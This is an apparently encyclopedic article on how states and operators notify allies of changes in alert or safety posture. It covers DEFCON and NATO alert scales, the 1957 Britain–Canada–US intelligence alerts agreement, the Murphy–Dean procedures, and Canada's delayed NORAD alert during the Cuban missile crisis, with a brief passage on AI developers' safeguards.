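# Notifying allies and governments of changes in alert or safety posture

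## What an alert notice is and what must be agreed in advance

An alert notice is a message from one state, military command or company telling another that it has changed, or is about to change, the readiness of its forces or its safeguards on a dangerous technology. Some senders must give notice under an agreement made in calmer times, while others do so as a courtesy or send none. Britain, Canada and the United States concluded an agreement on alerts in 1957, and nuclear adversaries later worked out their own notices. Operators of nuclear power plants report to the governments that license them, and in 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence. All these arrangements face the same difficulty, because a notice is most useful when the sender is busiest and least inclined to send one.

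### Alert scales

An alert posture is the declared state of readiness of a military force, usually one step on a fixed scale. The best-known scale is the American one, DEFCON, short for defence readiness condition, which runs from 5 (normal readiness) to 1 (maximum readiness). Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* points out that screenwriters often get this order backwards. Commanders write plans for each step in advance, and when they are ordered to go to DEFCON 3, they carry out their DEFCON 3 plans.

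The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, defined the five steps in a memorandum, and The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) quotes the definitions. The table summarises them next to the terms that NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, was using when the scale was introduced.

| DEFCON | Meaning | NORAD's own term in 1959 |
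|---|---|---|
| 5 | Normal readiness, which forces can keep up indefinitely alongside routine training | Normal Readiness |
| 4 | Closer intelligence watch and continuing analysis of the area of tension | Normal Readiness, with increased intelligence watch |
| 3 | Some forces go above normal readiness | Increased Readiness, Conditions 1 Alpha and 2 Bravo |
| 2 | A further increase, short of the maximum; some deployments and civil measures may follow | Increased Readiness, Conditions 3 Charlie and 4 Delta |
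| 1 | Maximum readiness to carry out war plans | Maximum Readiness (Air Defence Readiness) |

Above these five, the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* lists emergency conditions for an attack that has begun or looks imminent.

Until 1959 each American command had its own scale. NORAD's history of its work that year records that the Joint Chiefs approved a uniform scale on 25 August and put it into effect on 1 November, because the variety could have led to "great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency". As the table shows, an officer in Washington who heard "Increased Readiness" from NORAD could not tell which of two quite different levels the command had reached. The Joint Chiefs' memorandum gives much the same reason, that a uniform scale would let headquarters interpret a command's posture faster.

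The Joint Chiefs set the DEFCON scale for American commands. NORAD, which answered to both the United States and Canada, kept its own regulation at first and translated its alert levels into the American scale whenever it wrote to Washington. A move from Alpha to Bravo changed NORAD's posture, but both levels counted as DEFCON 3, so a notice on the American scale would not have shown the change. NORAD did not send the Canadian chiefs of staff a new regulation adopting the American steps until January 1960. NORAD's history does not support Smithsonian magazine's account that the two countries agreed on the scale together after communication mix-ups in an exercise.

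An alert level also means little without the name of the force it applies to, because different commands and bases can be at different levels at the same time. Smithsonian magazine counts at least a dozen alerts since 1959 that covered only a limited area, and four that were worldwide.

NATO's Cold War alert system had three formal stages, called simple, reinforced and general alert. NATO's *Study on Alert Measures in Support of Berlin Contingency Plans* (1962), written in case the Soviet Union blocked Western access to Berlin, sets out who could declare each one. The alliance's senior commanders normally declared a simple or reinforced alert after the member governments had approved it through their representatives on the NATO Council. A general alert needed a decision by the Council, or by the representatives acting individually for their governments. The system also had a state of military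 vigilance for long periods of tension, and two states for surprise attack, Orange and Scarlet, which commanders could declare themselves as far as each government had delegated the authority. (NATO's later doctrine, *AJP-01*, cites 2001 guidelines for a NATO Crisis Response System, so the three stages belong to the Cold War.) Unlike the DEFCON definitions, which describe what forces do, the NATO stages also fix whose agreement a commander needs, which matters more to an ally than the alert level itself.

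### Notification, consultation and consent

Notification means telling another party about a change without giving it a say in the decision. Consultation means asking for its view first, without being bound by the answer. Requiring consent means the change cannot take effect until the other party agrees.

Notification, consultation and consent all came up between Washington and Ottawa in October 1962. President Kennedy notified the Canadian prime minister, John Diefenbaker, of the blockade of Cuba shortly before announcing it on television. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Diefenbaker was angry that the Americans had not consulted him earlier. When Washington wanted Canadian forces at the equivalent of DEFCON 3, it needed the consent of the Canadian government, which took two days to give it.

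Consent is the hardest of these to agree in advance. NATO members had attached "national reservations" to many alert measures, meaning that a government accepted a measure on paper but kept the right to decide at the time whether to apply it. The alliance's Standing Group, the military body that wrote the 1962 study, complained that commanders could not know whether or when a reserved measure would come into force, and that the resulting queries would overload communications just as operations began. It added that many measures needed several days to work, so lifting a reservation at the last minute "may well prove disastrous". These were military concerns, and it is understandable that an elected government would want to keep control of some measures, since the list for a reinforced alert included censorship of private communications, requisitioning and preparations to evacuate inhabited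 areas. The Standing Group proposed only that a government that could not yet lift a reservation should at least tell commanders when, or in what circumstances, it would.

Notices of every kind also differ in timing. Prior notice arrives before the change takes effect. Other notices arrive at the same time or afterwards, as in October 1973, when the allies learned of the American alert once it was under way. Kennedy's call to Diefenbaker counts as prior notice of the blockade, but a few hours or minutes of warning leave the recipient time to react and hardly any chance to influence the decision. Notice given afterwards can at least help the recipient make sense of what its radar has been showing and decide what to do with its own forces.

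### Why tell an ally, and why not

The plainest reason to tell an ally about an alert is that part of it happens on the ally's territory. An agreement that took effect on 30 June 1959 allowed American interceptors under NORAD to carry nuclear air-to-air weapons into Canadian airspace whenever NORAD's commander declared Air Defence Readiness or a higher alert level.

An alert may also endanger an ally that had no part in it. The Soviet missiles in Cuba could reach Canadian targets as well as American ones, and Canadian ministers worried in 1962 that raising their own alert might provoke Moscow. Canadian officials were already growing anxious in 1959 that flights over their country by nuclear-armed American bombers might set off a war, according to State Department memos summarised in the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021).

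If American aircraft move and the Soviet Union reacts, an ally that doesn't know about the American move may also mistake the Soviet reaction for preparations to attack.

Three considerations pull the other way: speed, secrecy and the fear of a veto. They are not equally good.

The need for speed is a strong argument against requiring allies' consent to an alert, but a weak one against notifying them. State Scarlet might leave a NATO commander only a few minutes, too little time to get consent from a dozen cabinets, but a message prepared in advance can be sent quickly. The National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 472d NSC Meeting* (1960) records General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, telling President Eisenhower that passing an attack warning to the White House meant pushing a button that played a prepared tape.

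Secrecy has more to it, since some alerts serve as signals that the sender would rather not explain. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, describe how President Nixon secretly had the Pentagon raise the readiness of nuclear forces in October 1969, hoping that Moscow would notice and lean on North Vietnam. Every ally in the know would have been one more place for the story to leak. (The secrecy bought little: the Soviet Union did not help, and Burr and Kimball think that it may have found the alert pointless or not credible.)

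Fear of a veto is probably the objection officials least like to write down. A notification agreement gives the ally no formal say, but a prime minister with a day's warning can still telephone, protest in public or refuse the use of a base. This is the only one of the three objections that grows stronger as the notice becomes more useful, and an arrangement that ignores it will tend to produce notices that arrive just too late for the ally to interfere.

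### The points to settle

Whatever the parties decide about consultation and consent, they must also agree on nine practical points in advance, so that two governments don't discover during a crisis that they understood one of these points differently.

1. Trigger: the event or change that obliges a party to send a notice. A step on a scale is easy to recognise, but changes within a step (Alpha to Bravo) slip through unless the text names them.
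2. Sender: the office that has to send it. Planners told Eisenhower in 1960 that commanders would declare DEFCONs too fast for him to hear before local officials made announcements. A duty that rests on a head of government may therefore rest on somebody who does not yet know.
3. Recipient: a named office with somebody awake in it. In October 1962 the Standing Group was still urging defence ministries, and the NATO Council itself, to develop procedures for working around the clock.
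4. Timing: a deadline, and a clock to measure it by. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) required Greenwich time in all emergency action messages, and one of their message formats had a separate line for the time at which the instructions took effect. Without both the time of sending and the time of effect, nobody can say afterwards whether a notice was prior.
5. Content: the new level, the forces or sites concerned, the reason and the likely duration. On 11 September 2001 the United States went to DEFCON 3 largely because, as the former missile launch officer Bruce Blair told Smithsonian magazine, it was the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases. The same order put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert. A foreign government that learned only the number would have had no means of telling guarded gates from preparations for nuclear war.
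6. Channel: the line that carries the message, and a second one for when the first fails. The DEFCON 3 alert of May 1960 set off so many telephone calls in Denver that the switchboards jammed. A faster line, on the other hand, may gain little. Eisenhower asked about a direct connection from the war room, heard that it would save two to three seconds, and dropped the idea.
7. Authentication: proof that the notice is genuine. A forged or mistaken one could lead the recipient to raise its own alert. The Joint Chiefs' procedures devote a whole chapter to authentication and codes.
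8. Drills: how the parties practise, and how they mark practice as practice.
9. Exceptions: when a sender may shorten the notice, delay it or leave it out. NATO commanders could declare a simple alert without asking first if waiting might endanger their forces, though only under authority that governments had already delegated. Eisenhower's wish that officers consult him on any DEFCON from 4 to 1 "if at all feasible" is much looser, because it leaves the judgement to the person in a hurry.

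The point about drills caused more argument than any other at that 1960 meeting. The National Security Council was discussing the May alert, which Defense Secretary Thomas Gates had ordered from Paris after the summit with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev collapsed. Civil defence officials in Denver had told the public that it was a test exercise. A naval officer at the meeting, Captain Aurand, said that it had not been a drill. Eisenhower replied that it was one, and Aurand answered that nobody had called it that. The president and his own staff still disagreed seven months later about whether the alert had been real, so an ally listening in at the time had little chance of knowing. Eisenhower had begun by asking what DEFCON meant, more than a year after the scale came into force. He then asked that commanders, and where necessary the public, be told clearly when an alert is routine practice.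 The scale already had a separate set of code words for exercises, from "Fade Out" for DEFCON 5 to "Cocked Pistol" for DEFCON 1.

### Safety posture

Organisations that have no forces to put on alert still have a safety posture, the set of safety and security measures that an operator or developer has in force at a given time. The American military has a version for its computers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Information Operations Condition (INFOCON)* recommends actions to "heighten or reduce defensive posture" against attacks on computer networks. At a nuclear power plant, the safety posture consists of the protective systems in working order, the staff on shift and the limits within which the reactor may run. For a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, it includes testing before release, filters on user requests, monitoring of the model's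 behaviour and security measures protecting the model itself. Some developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards that apply at each level of model capability. These frameworks come closest to an alert scale.

A lowered safeguard is as much a change in posture as a raised alert. Military staffs treat reductions as changes too. At the end of the Cuban crisis, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1962) reported to the defence secretary that commands had authority to return to DEFCON 5 except where particular situations required otherwise, and listed the measures that had ended, including the airborne alert of part of the bomber force. For an ally, this was mostly good news. With safety measures, however, the dangerous change is usually a reduction, such as taking a backup pump out of service or switching off a filter for a test. Such changes are also harder to notice. Jammed switchboards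 and curious reporters exposed the alert of May 1960 within hours, but a government may have no way of knowing that a company has suspended a safeguard unless the company reports it.

Any of these arrangements, military or civil, can be judged by what the sender had promised, what it sent, how long the message took, and what the recipient could still do when it arrived. The last is the hardest to establish from documents, and it usually decides how well the arrangement worked. A notice can meet its deadline, name the right level and reach the right office, yet leave the recipient time only to acknowledge it, while a late and incomplete notice may still give a government enough time to move its own forces, warn its public or ask the sender to wait.

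## The 1957 alerts agreement between Britain, Canada and the United States

In the Tripartite Intelligence Alerts Agreement, made through an exchange of letters in May 1957, Britain, Canada and the United States promised to share any intelligence suggesting that war was about to reach the NATO area. They did not promise to consult each other before acting on such intelligence, or to report the readiness of their own forces. Most of what is publicly known about the agreement comes from Canadian files, because Canada has released more than its allies. The fullest account is Timothy Sayle's *The Next War* (2025), a history of how the three countries watched for signs of a third world war.

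### Why London and Ottawa wanted it

In December 1954 NATO adopted a strategy based on the assumption that a major war would open with a Soviet surprise attack and that the alliance would use nuclear weapons from the outset. Calling a military alert therefore came close to deciding on nuclear war. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, feared that NATO's draft alert system would in theory let commanders start a nuclear war on their own authority. He raised this in Paris with John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, and Lester Pearson, the Canadian external affairs minister. Their talk led to the idea of a three-way warning system.

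American staff at the National Indications Center, in the Pentagon basement, watched day and night for signs of war. British officials said privately that they wanted a working link to the center "in order that we might inject words of caution" into American deliberations.

Canada had a more specific complaint. The American air defence command had been calling alerts that also put its Canadian counterpart on alert, without telling Ottawa precisely what had prompted them. Bill Crean chaired Canada's Joint Intelligence Committee, which pooled the work of the country's intelligence branches (Britain had a committee of the same name). He wanted the evidence to reach Ottawa before the alert did, so Canadian ministers could judge it for themselves.

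In January 1955 the British committee distinguished operational alerts, which change what military forces do, from "intelligence alerts", its new term for alerts that only keep analysts at their desks and warn ministers. The committee wanted to ensure that no commander would mistake an intelligence alert for permission to act. The later agreement relied on this distinction.

### How dropping consultation made agreement possible

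The British and Canadian ambassadors put the idea to Washington in the spring of 1955 and waited until November for a confusing reply. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had meanwhile told the Canadians that the chiefs were reluctant to accept any consultation with foreign powers. He said it was hard enough to get the Pentagon and the CIA to coordinate with each other. The difficulty was real, as an American air force intelligence chief admitted that several agencies were unwilling to show their raw evidence even to the American committee that assessed it.

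Robert Amory, a deputy director of the CIA, made a personal promise instead. If the American committee held an emergency meeting on something important to Canada, he would tell the Canadian liaison officer in Washington himself, and would override the rules if the matter was serious enough. The promise depended on Amory being in his office and remembering to inform Canada during a crisis. The liaison officer was also not on duty round the clock and had no ready line of communication to Ottawa.

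Amory was more helpful in February 1956, when he told Crean that the Canadian draft mixed up two requests, one for information during a crisis and one for consultation between governments. He doubted that the United States would accept any duty to ask another government's view before acting. In response, the Canadians sent Washington two letters, one on each subject. Officials there approved the letter on intelligence relatively quickly but took much longer over the one on consultation.

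That summer Patrick Dean, Crean's British counterpart, heard in Washington that the original approach had "rather frightened" the Americans. He drew the same conclusion and proposed three-way talks on intelligence only. The Suez crisis interrupted his effort but left the British government keener than ever on an agreement, and in March 1957 Prime Minister Harold Macmillan won President Eisenhower's backing when they met in Bermuda. The intelligence chiefs met at the CIA a few days later, and the agreement was settled in six weeks.

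The agreed wording began as a Canadian draft. If one of the three governments concluded that there was "a likelihood of hostilities immediately threatening the NATO area", it would keep the other two informed. Its intelligence authorities would automatically send them all the intelligence behind that conclusion by the fastest means, along with background and their own assessment. The Americans added the word "immediately". They also expected each ally to staff its warning centre around the clock, a condition the Canadians thought was aimed at Britain. A reply from Robert Murphy of the State Department brought the agreement into effect on 8 May, according to the University of Toronto's summary, *Letter from Robert Murphy to Arnold Heeney*. The three governments agreed not to register it with the United Nations.

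The duty to notify allies "automatically" applied only once a government had reached its own conclusion about the evidence, so one that had alarming evidence but was still undecided did not have to tell the others. The agreement also covered only evidence of coming hostilities, not the activities of the three countries' own forces, although these could easily cause hostilities. An American estimate of June 1957 acknowledged that the United States might step up reconnaissance flights over Soviet territory in a crisis, and that such flights could provoke an attack. Crean thought it "most desirable" that Canada hear of them beforehand, but the agreement did not require the United States to tell it.

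Britain and Canada had set out to influence American decisions and settled for seeing the evidence. The bargain still seems sensible, because the alternative on offer was to take Amory's word, and a government that knows what the American government knows can at least telephone and argue.

### The Murphy–Dean procedures

A year later, a separate document gave Britain a form of consultation over the nuclear bombers and missiles on British soil, where it had some leverage. Dean and Murphy worked out how the two governments would decide to launch them, and signed their *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* on 7 June 1958.

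The procedures distinguish two kinds of warning. Strategic warning is intelligence that the enemy may be about to attack, early enough to bring forces to full readiness. Tactical warning means that an attack is imminent or under way, as when bombers appear on radar. In both cases the president and the prime minister would speak personally and decide jointly whether to commit the forces based in Britain. But on tactical warning, the head of the American Strategic Air Command could launch his alert bombers before they spoke. The bombers would fly towards their targets but would not pass a set line without new orders.

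The evidence for that conversation was to come through the 1957 agreement. According to a clause Sayle quotes, if there was strategic warning, the Americans would already have sent London and Ottawa the intelligence and their evaluation of it under the tripartite procedure. British officials therefore counted the alerts agreement among their arrangements for using nuclear weapons, which helps to explain why they were later so strict about what was sent over the line.

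The joint decision was subject to "the circumstances at the time". The National Security Archive (2005), which published the American side of these exchanges, reads that phrase as a deliberate escape clause. It quotes a State Department official's briefing to Murphy: "we can accept no limitation upon United States freedom of action". The procedures did not cover American forces based elsewhere, and the United States kept the right to move its aircraft out of Britain. Britain therefore had a say over attacks from its own territory, as far as time allowed, but could not veto an American decision to go to war.

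### Lines, ciphers and the last 100 feet

Nobody had yet settled how to send the warnings. When an American team arrived in London in October 1957 to discuss the equipment, the British were not ready and the Canadians had no one to send. Dean then suggested using a new transatlantic cable. It would normally carry ordinary telegrams, but in a crisis any of the three capitals could throw a switch to clear the line for alert messages.

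Crean objected because Canada's other intelligence and its diplomatic reports from London used the same route, so an alert would have cut Canada off from much of its other information. Ottawa would have been left with radio, which was likely to fail in such an emergency, while the British and Americans had a direct cable between their signals intelligence agencies.

He proposed instead that clerks encipher each message on Rockex, a Canadian-developed machine, and then send it over the shared cable ahead of all other traffic. This was a few minutes slower than using a line that enciphered as it transmitted, but Dean accepted the delay. Everyone who used these systems knew that most of the time was spent assembling officials after a message arrived.

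A Canadian study in April 1958, before any alert traffic had begun, found that emergency messages from Europe and the Far East went out in 15 to 20 minutes. Once in Ottawa, they took two hours "to progress the 100 feet" to the Joint Indications Room, the office that was supposed to act on them. A faster cipher would not have shortened the delay in Ottawa.

The link between Ottawa and Washington had a similar flaw. The "so-called direct line" ran through both countries' signals intelligence agencies, and operators had to re-encipher messages at each end. A truly direct line would cost $1,000 a month. The Americans offered alternatives that ran through one of the embassies, but the Canadians preferred to pay for the direct line, partly because with a switched line "in a crisis somebody might forget to turn the switch on".

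In April 1958 the three countries also agreed on how to mark messages. The prefix ALE, from "alert", meant that the sender was calling an alert or answering one, and it was followed by letters for the capital (ALE-LON for London, ALE-OTT for Ottawa, ALE-WAS for Washington). Routine messages later got different prefixes (JICLON, JICOTT and CIAWAS), so a clerk could tell how urgent a message was without reading it.

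### What counted as an alert

The three governments took longer to agree on what an alert was. In May 1958 the British proposed that any capital that changed its own state of alert because of Soviet behaviour should tell the other two. At a meeting in June the Americans pointed out that this could only mean intelligence alerts, since military alerts were a separate matter. Even for intelligence alerts, the three countries had no common scale. Canada then adopted the British stages while Britain was adopting the Canadian ones, so the two still did not match. They next agreed on the original British version, in which a "pre-alert" came first, then stage 2, then stage 1 as the most serious. In 1959 they went back to the Canadian scheme of stages 1, 2 and 3. An official who had missed one of these changes could easily have misread a stage number.

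Work on the list of warning signs went better. In October 1958 a working group agreed on 35 "critical Sino-Soviet bloc actions" that analysts in all three capitals would look for. Some were obvious, such as a declaration of war. Others took more expertise to spot, such as signs that submarines were receiving attack orders, or the arrival of interrogators and medical units in forward areas. The group recommended reviewing the list twice a year, as Soviet capabilities changed.

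In the October report, the working group also restricted alert traffic to "critical intelligence" and whatever the recipients needed to assess it. Intelligence was critical if it concerned a threat to the NATO area so serious that it "may require the immediate attention of the heads of the three governments". Britain had wanted to send weekly surveys and comments over the system to keep the line working and the operators in practice. Canada had gone further and drafted a plan to use the common list at intelligence collection points around the world, with a codeword such as MAYHEM to flag their findings. Amory thought the British plan excessive and warned that the Canadian one would delay a system "already long overdue".

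All this came too late for the Middle East crisis of July 1958, when American marines landed in Lebanon. The United States raised the readiness of its Strategic Air Command, and the jointly run NORAD also went on alert, without consultation with Ottawa. The Canadian committee responded by asking for a daily report that included "the movement of friendly forces".

### The first message and the widening of 1959

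The network was working by late November 1958 but carried no ALE messages in its first month. On 11 December the Canadian committee, worried again about the Middle East, declared a stage 1 intelligence alert. On 15 December it sent the first ALE message, asking London and Washington for their assessments. The four-day delay was long for an alarm, but the allies complained about something else.

The British said Canada had misused the prefix, since a crisis in the Middle East did not directly threaten the NATO area. Canada's liaison officer in Washington called this reading "legalistic" and pointed out that earlier trouble in the region had led both NATO and NORAD to raise their readiness. CIA officials were less concerned about where the crisis was, and one thought the Canadian message perfectly proper. General Charles Cabell, the agency's deputy director, was furious that the United States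 had not answered as fast as it had promised.

The American intelligence board held that any use of the circuit should signal high-level concern, and that "working level traffic" would weaken that signal. The Canadians replied that the message mattered, not the circuit that carried it. Both positions had merit. Governments would soon ignore a circuit that carried every worry, but one reserved for the final hours before a world war would hardly ever be used, and by then there would be little left to discuss. The Canadians had more to lose from hearing nothing than from a false alarm, because they had ministers to brief and few sources of their own.

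Within months the British changed their minds, for reasons Sayle could not establish. In March 1959 they proposed letting any of the three countries ask the others about a critical situation anywhere in the world. They gave the example of a Middle Eastern crisis in which Britain might want to intervene. The Americans disliked this because any answer would need the agreement of their whole intelligence community.

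Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, then offered to extend the agreement itself to aggression by the Soviet Union, China or their allies outside the NATO area. John Starnes, by then chairman of the Canadian committee, welcomed this because the Americans had tended to treat the recent crisis in the Taiwan Strait "as their business alone". But he disliked limiting the extension to communist countries. He asked what would happen if Iraq suddenly seized Kuwait, though he admitted that the example was perhaps exaggerated. The governments agreed on the wider terms that autumn, but Dulles still insisted that the line be used only for situations of the highest priority.

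### The severed cables

In late February 1959, before the widening, five transatlantic cables off Newfoundland broke while a Soviet trawler, the *Novorossisk*, was nearby. Cable-cutting was on the list of warning signs because an attacker would want to stop the allies from communicating, and the three governments exchanged seven ALE messages.

*The Next War* credits Canada with the first of them. *Tough Break*, a later article by Sayle based on newly released files, reports that the CIA invoked the agreement after the telephone company AT&T told the American government about the breaks. Within a couple of days the CIA concluded that war was not imminent, and London and Ottawa accepted this assessment. The CIA would have judged differently if the Soviet Union had also started jamming the radio circuits.

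Then the three governments disagreed over what to do. The American navy ordered the destroyer *Hale* to stop and board the trawler under an 1884 convention protecting submarine cables. Canadian ministers were shocked and tried to get the order withdrawn through their navy's representative in Washington and their ambassador, but the Americans refused. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker kept the Canadian destroyers away from the rendezvous. The boarding party found a ship equipped for deep-sea fishing, with its papers in order and a cooperative captain.

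As Sayle says, the exchange of intelligence was a success. The allies shared what they knew within days and agreed on what it meant. They disagreed about what to do, which the negotiators had deliberately left out of the 1957 agreement. Canada knew enough to object in time, but its objection changed only where its own ships went.

The incident also exposed a weakness in the channel. Alert messages depended on transatlantic cables, with radio as the backup, and American nuclear tests had confirmed that the blasts disrupted radio. British intelligence officials saw at once that an enemy who cut every cable and jammed the radio would leave them unable to communicate with North America. The network's owners had to start looking for a replacement when it was only a few months old.

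### October 1962

The agreement might have been expected to matter in an emergency like the Cuban missile crisis. On 18 October 1962 John McCone, who had succeeded Dulles at the CIA, invited three Canadian intelligence officials who were in Washington for a conference to lunch at his house. One of them, J. J. McCardle, the new chairman of the Canadian committee, brought up Cuba, and McCone told them that the Soviet Union had installed about 40 offensive missiles there.

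McCone asked his guests not to tell their government, because President Kennedy was going to send an envoy. McCardle said he could not keep the news to himself. He reported it to senior officials in Ottawa, who told Diefenbaker, so the prime minister already knew when the envoy, Livingston Merchant, arrived on 22 October. The lunch gave Ottawa several days' notice, but the government still hesitated later over raising the readiness of its own forces. McCone's disclosure was the sort of personal favour that Amory had offered in 1955 and that the Canadians had spent two years trying to replace with a system.

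The Canadian warning system did operate during the crisis. McCardle put a duty officer on continuous watch on the afternoon of 22 October. The next day his committee agreed on a stage 2 intelligence alert, stopped test messages on the tripartite network, presumably to keep the line clear, and arranged to be told quickly of any cable breaks. The committee moved to stage 1, the more serious level, on 26 October and returned to stage 2 on 28 October, when Moscow announced that it would withdraw the missiles. The minutes of 23 October contain no mention of ALE messages.

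It is unclear whether any alerts came later. The surviving records do not show whether Canadian analysts moved to stage 1 on their own judgement or because an ally had sent an alert. An aide to the external affairs minister recalled years later that he had carried a sealed envelope to Diefenbaker on the evening of 27 October. The envelope, he said, concerned an American intention to bomb the missile sites that night. The message may have come over the network, but nobody has found the document. Sayle concludes that the agreement was probably not invoked.

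His explanation is that the system was not designed for this kind of crisis. The three governments had built it to detect a Soviet offensive, but in October 1962 the decision to escalate lay with the United States. Canadian planners had avoided the possibility that Washington might be the one to choose war, because it was too politically awkward to put on paper.

This argument is persuasive about habits of mind but less persuasive about the terms of the agreement. Since 1959 the agreement had covered aggression beyond the NATO area, and nuclear missiles within reach of Washington and Canadian cities surely required the immediate attention of three heads of government. An American official who wanted to send an ALE message on 18 October could easily have justified it. Secrecy may be the simpler explanation. Kennedy wanted to choose how and when his allies heard, and an ALE message would have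 set off a prearranged round of telephone calls and emergency meetings in two foreign capitals. McCone's request at lunch also supports this explanation, although no released document gives secrecy as the reason, and many records of the warning system are still closed.

### A system that nobody cancelled

The warning lists kept growing after Cuba and came to include one for "Asian communist" actions, which the three governments agreed to show to Australia and New Zealand. But according to a memorandum from the 1970s, the last live alert message was sent in 1966. A CIA official called the system "semi-dormant". Relations with Moscow had eased, and the allies now had other networks, above all the American CRITICOMM, which carried urgent warnings and everyday intelligence.

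Test messages still continued, and by 1972 operators were sending them three times a week. When the United States proposed shutting down the separate alert network in 1970, Britain and Canada objected, fearing that a crisis would overload CRITICOMM. Crean had raised a similar concern about shared lines in 1958. Britain dropped its objection in 1973, and Canada agreed, after some hesitation, to look for a more efficient way to carry out the agreement.

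These arguments were about equipment, and Sayle has found no evidence that any of the three governments ever proposed ending the agreement itself. Canadian crisis procedures still included it in 1991, after the fall of the Berlin Wall. In 2013, a guide for a senior official at Canada's signals intelligence agency still described both the original terms and the 1959 extension.

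## NORAD readiness and the Canadian delay of October 1962

The 1957 alerts agreement covered intelligence about the Soviet Union but not the readiness of the three countries' own forces. For Canada, this gap mattered most in air defence. NORAD's commander, an American general, controlled air defence units from both countries and answered to both countries' chiefs of staff, so his decisions about readiness also concerned Canadian squadrons.

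The two governments set out NORAD's terms in an exchange of notes in May 1958. The commander was to work within an air defence concept approved by the "appropriate authorities" of both countries, who were also to approve his wartime plans in advance. The historian Jocelyn Ghent points out in *Canada, the United States, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the notes gave no procedure for a state between peace and war, such as DEFCON 3, and did not say who the appropriate authorities were.

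From the start, officials at External Affairs, Canada's foreign ministry, had wanted the United States to consult Canada, not merely inform it, even when NORAD might have to act almost immediately. *Confronting the 'Essence of Decision'*, by the Canadian defence researchers Gladman and Archambault (2010), traces how this concern got into the notes, which called for "the fullest possible consultation" on all matters affecting the defence of North America. Two months later, during the Lebanon crisis, NORAD went on alert without anyone consulting Ottawa.

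The officials cared about who decided to raise an alert and did not object to alerts as such. In April 1959, during tension over Berlin, they advised Prime Minister John Diefenbaker that NORAD could reasonably raise its readiness, since its forces were purely defensive.

### The readiness agreement of 1959

In October 1959 General Nathan Twining, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, told NORAD that the Canadian and American governments had signed an agreement on raising its readiness in periods of international tension. The agreement took effect on 2 October. When "factors of overriding political significance" were involved, the two countries' chiefs of staff had to consult their own political authorities and agree on any increase. Those authorities were to hold parallel talks and agree too. If they decided to let NORAD's commander raise readiness, they would also decide whether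 to announce it and in what words. In the meantime, the commander would receive a steady supply of information about the world situation to help him anticipate changes in either direction.

In political cases, the agreement required consent, not just consultation. But the published terms do not specify who decides whether a case is political. American censors have also blacked out the passage just before these rules and another just after them. The first probably describes what the commander could order on his own, since the surviving text begins with the cases that needed a joint decision. If so, only the exceptions to the general rule are public, and nobody outside government can tell how much NORAD could do before a Canadian minister heard about it.

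The agreement also provided that both sets of chiefs would hear of important training exercises in advance, whenever possible, so that their governments could handle public comment. That autumn NORAD was planning Sky Hawk, an exercise in which about 1,500 fighters would practise against American bombers. The planners had moved the dates to avoid Khrushchev's visit to the United States, but Diefenbaker's government still thought the timing provocative and vetoed the exercise. Advance notice had given Canada a veto in practice, and American officials worried the following year that Canada would withdraw again.

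### From Merchant's visit to the public announcement

Ghent reconstructed the Canadian side of the Cuban crisis from interviews with 14 of the 21 cabinet ministers and with the service chiefs. The following sequence of events in October 1962 comes from her account and the documents that Gladman and Archambault collected.

- 16 October: President Kennedy sees photographs of the Soviet missile sites in Cuba.
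- 19 October: Kennedy warns the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, through the British ambassador, that a crisis is close.
- 22 October, about 10 a.m.: Ottawa learns that Livingston Merchant, a former American ambassador to Canada, will arrive that afternoon with a message from Kennedy.
- 22 October, late afternoon: Merchant briefs Diefenbaker, External Affairs Minister Howard Green and Defence Minister Douglas Harkness, about an hour and a half before Kennedy speaks on television.
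- 22 October, evening: Kennedy announces the blockade and American forces go to DEFCON 3. A request for Canada's NORAD units to do the same arrives through military channels. Diefenbaker tells Harkness to wait for the cabinet, and Harkness orders the alert anyway.
- 23 October: The cabinet meets twice and decides nothing.
- 24 October: The blockade takes effect. A third cabinet meeting ends without a decision, although three-quarters of the ministers now favour an alert. The American bomber force and some naval units move to DEFCON 2. In the afternoon Harkness persuades Diefenbaker to approve DEFCON 3.
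- 25 October: Diefenbaker announces the alert in the House of Commons.

In his message, Merchant described the blockade and a resolution that Washington planned to put to the United Nations, but he did not ask for an alert. When Harkness asked which stages of alert the American forces would go to, and when, he found the visitors' information "hazy". Canada therefore had no usable notice of the alert, although it had an hour and a half's notice of the blockade.

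Diefenbaker did get one thing changed in that time. He objected to a sentence in Kennedy's speech about the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and Merchant telephoned Washington and had it removed. (Diefenbaker's memoirs and The Canadian Encyclopedia also describe a telephone conversation between the prime minister and Kennedy. Ghent could not verify it, and Diefenbaker had earlier given a different version.)

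That evening Harkness met the service chiefs, who all wanted to match the American alert but were less sure who could order it. The chairman of the chiefs, Air Chief Marshal Frank Miller, at first thought he could, because he had approved similar alerts in exercises. Harkness had doubts, so they checked the War Books, which listed emergency measures and who could order each one. The old War Book gave the decision to the prime minister and cabinet, while a new one, which the cabinet had not yet approved, gave it to the defence minister. Harkness went to see Diefenbaker, expecting routine approval, but Diefenbaker refused. Harkness then authorised the alert himself. The forces carried out nearly everything it required except the steps that the public and the prime minister would have noticed, such as an official announcement and the recall of men on leave.

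The navy had already gone further. Its chief had, on his own initiative, ordered the Atlantic fleet to prepare for sea, and Harkness approved the order some hours later. Rear Admiral Kenneth Dyer, who commanded on the Atlantic coast, presented the deployment as a repeat of a NATO exercise held the month before. "In effect," he told Ghent, "we went to our war stations." Canadian ships tracked Soviet submarines, which freed American ships to move south and join the blockade. Featherstone (2019), a sonar operator on the destroyer *Kootenay* during the operation, writes in *Civil-Military Relations* that his ship sailed at about noon on 25 October, after Diefenbaker's approval, and found submarines only 30 to 50 miles off Nova Scotia.

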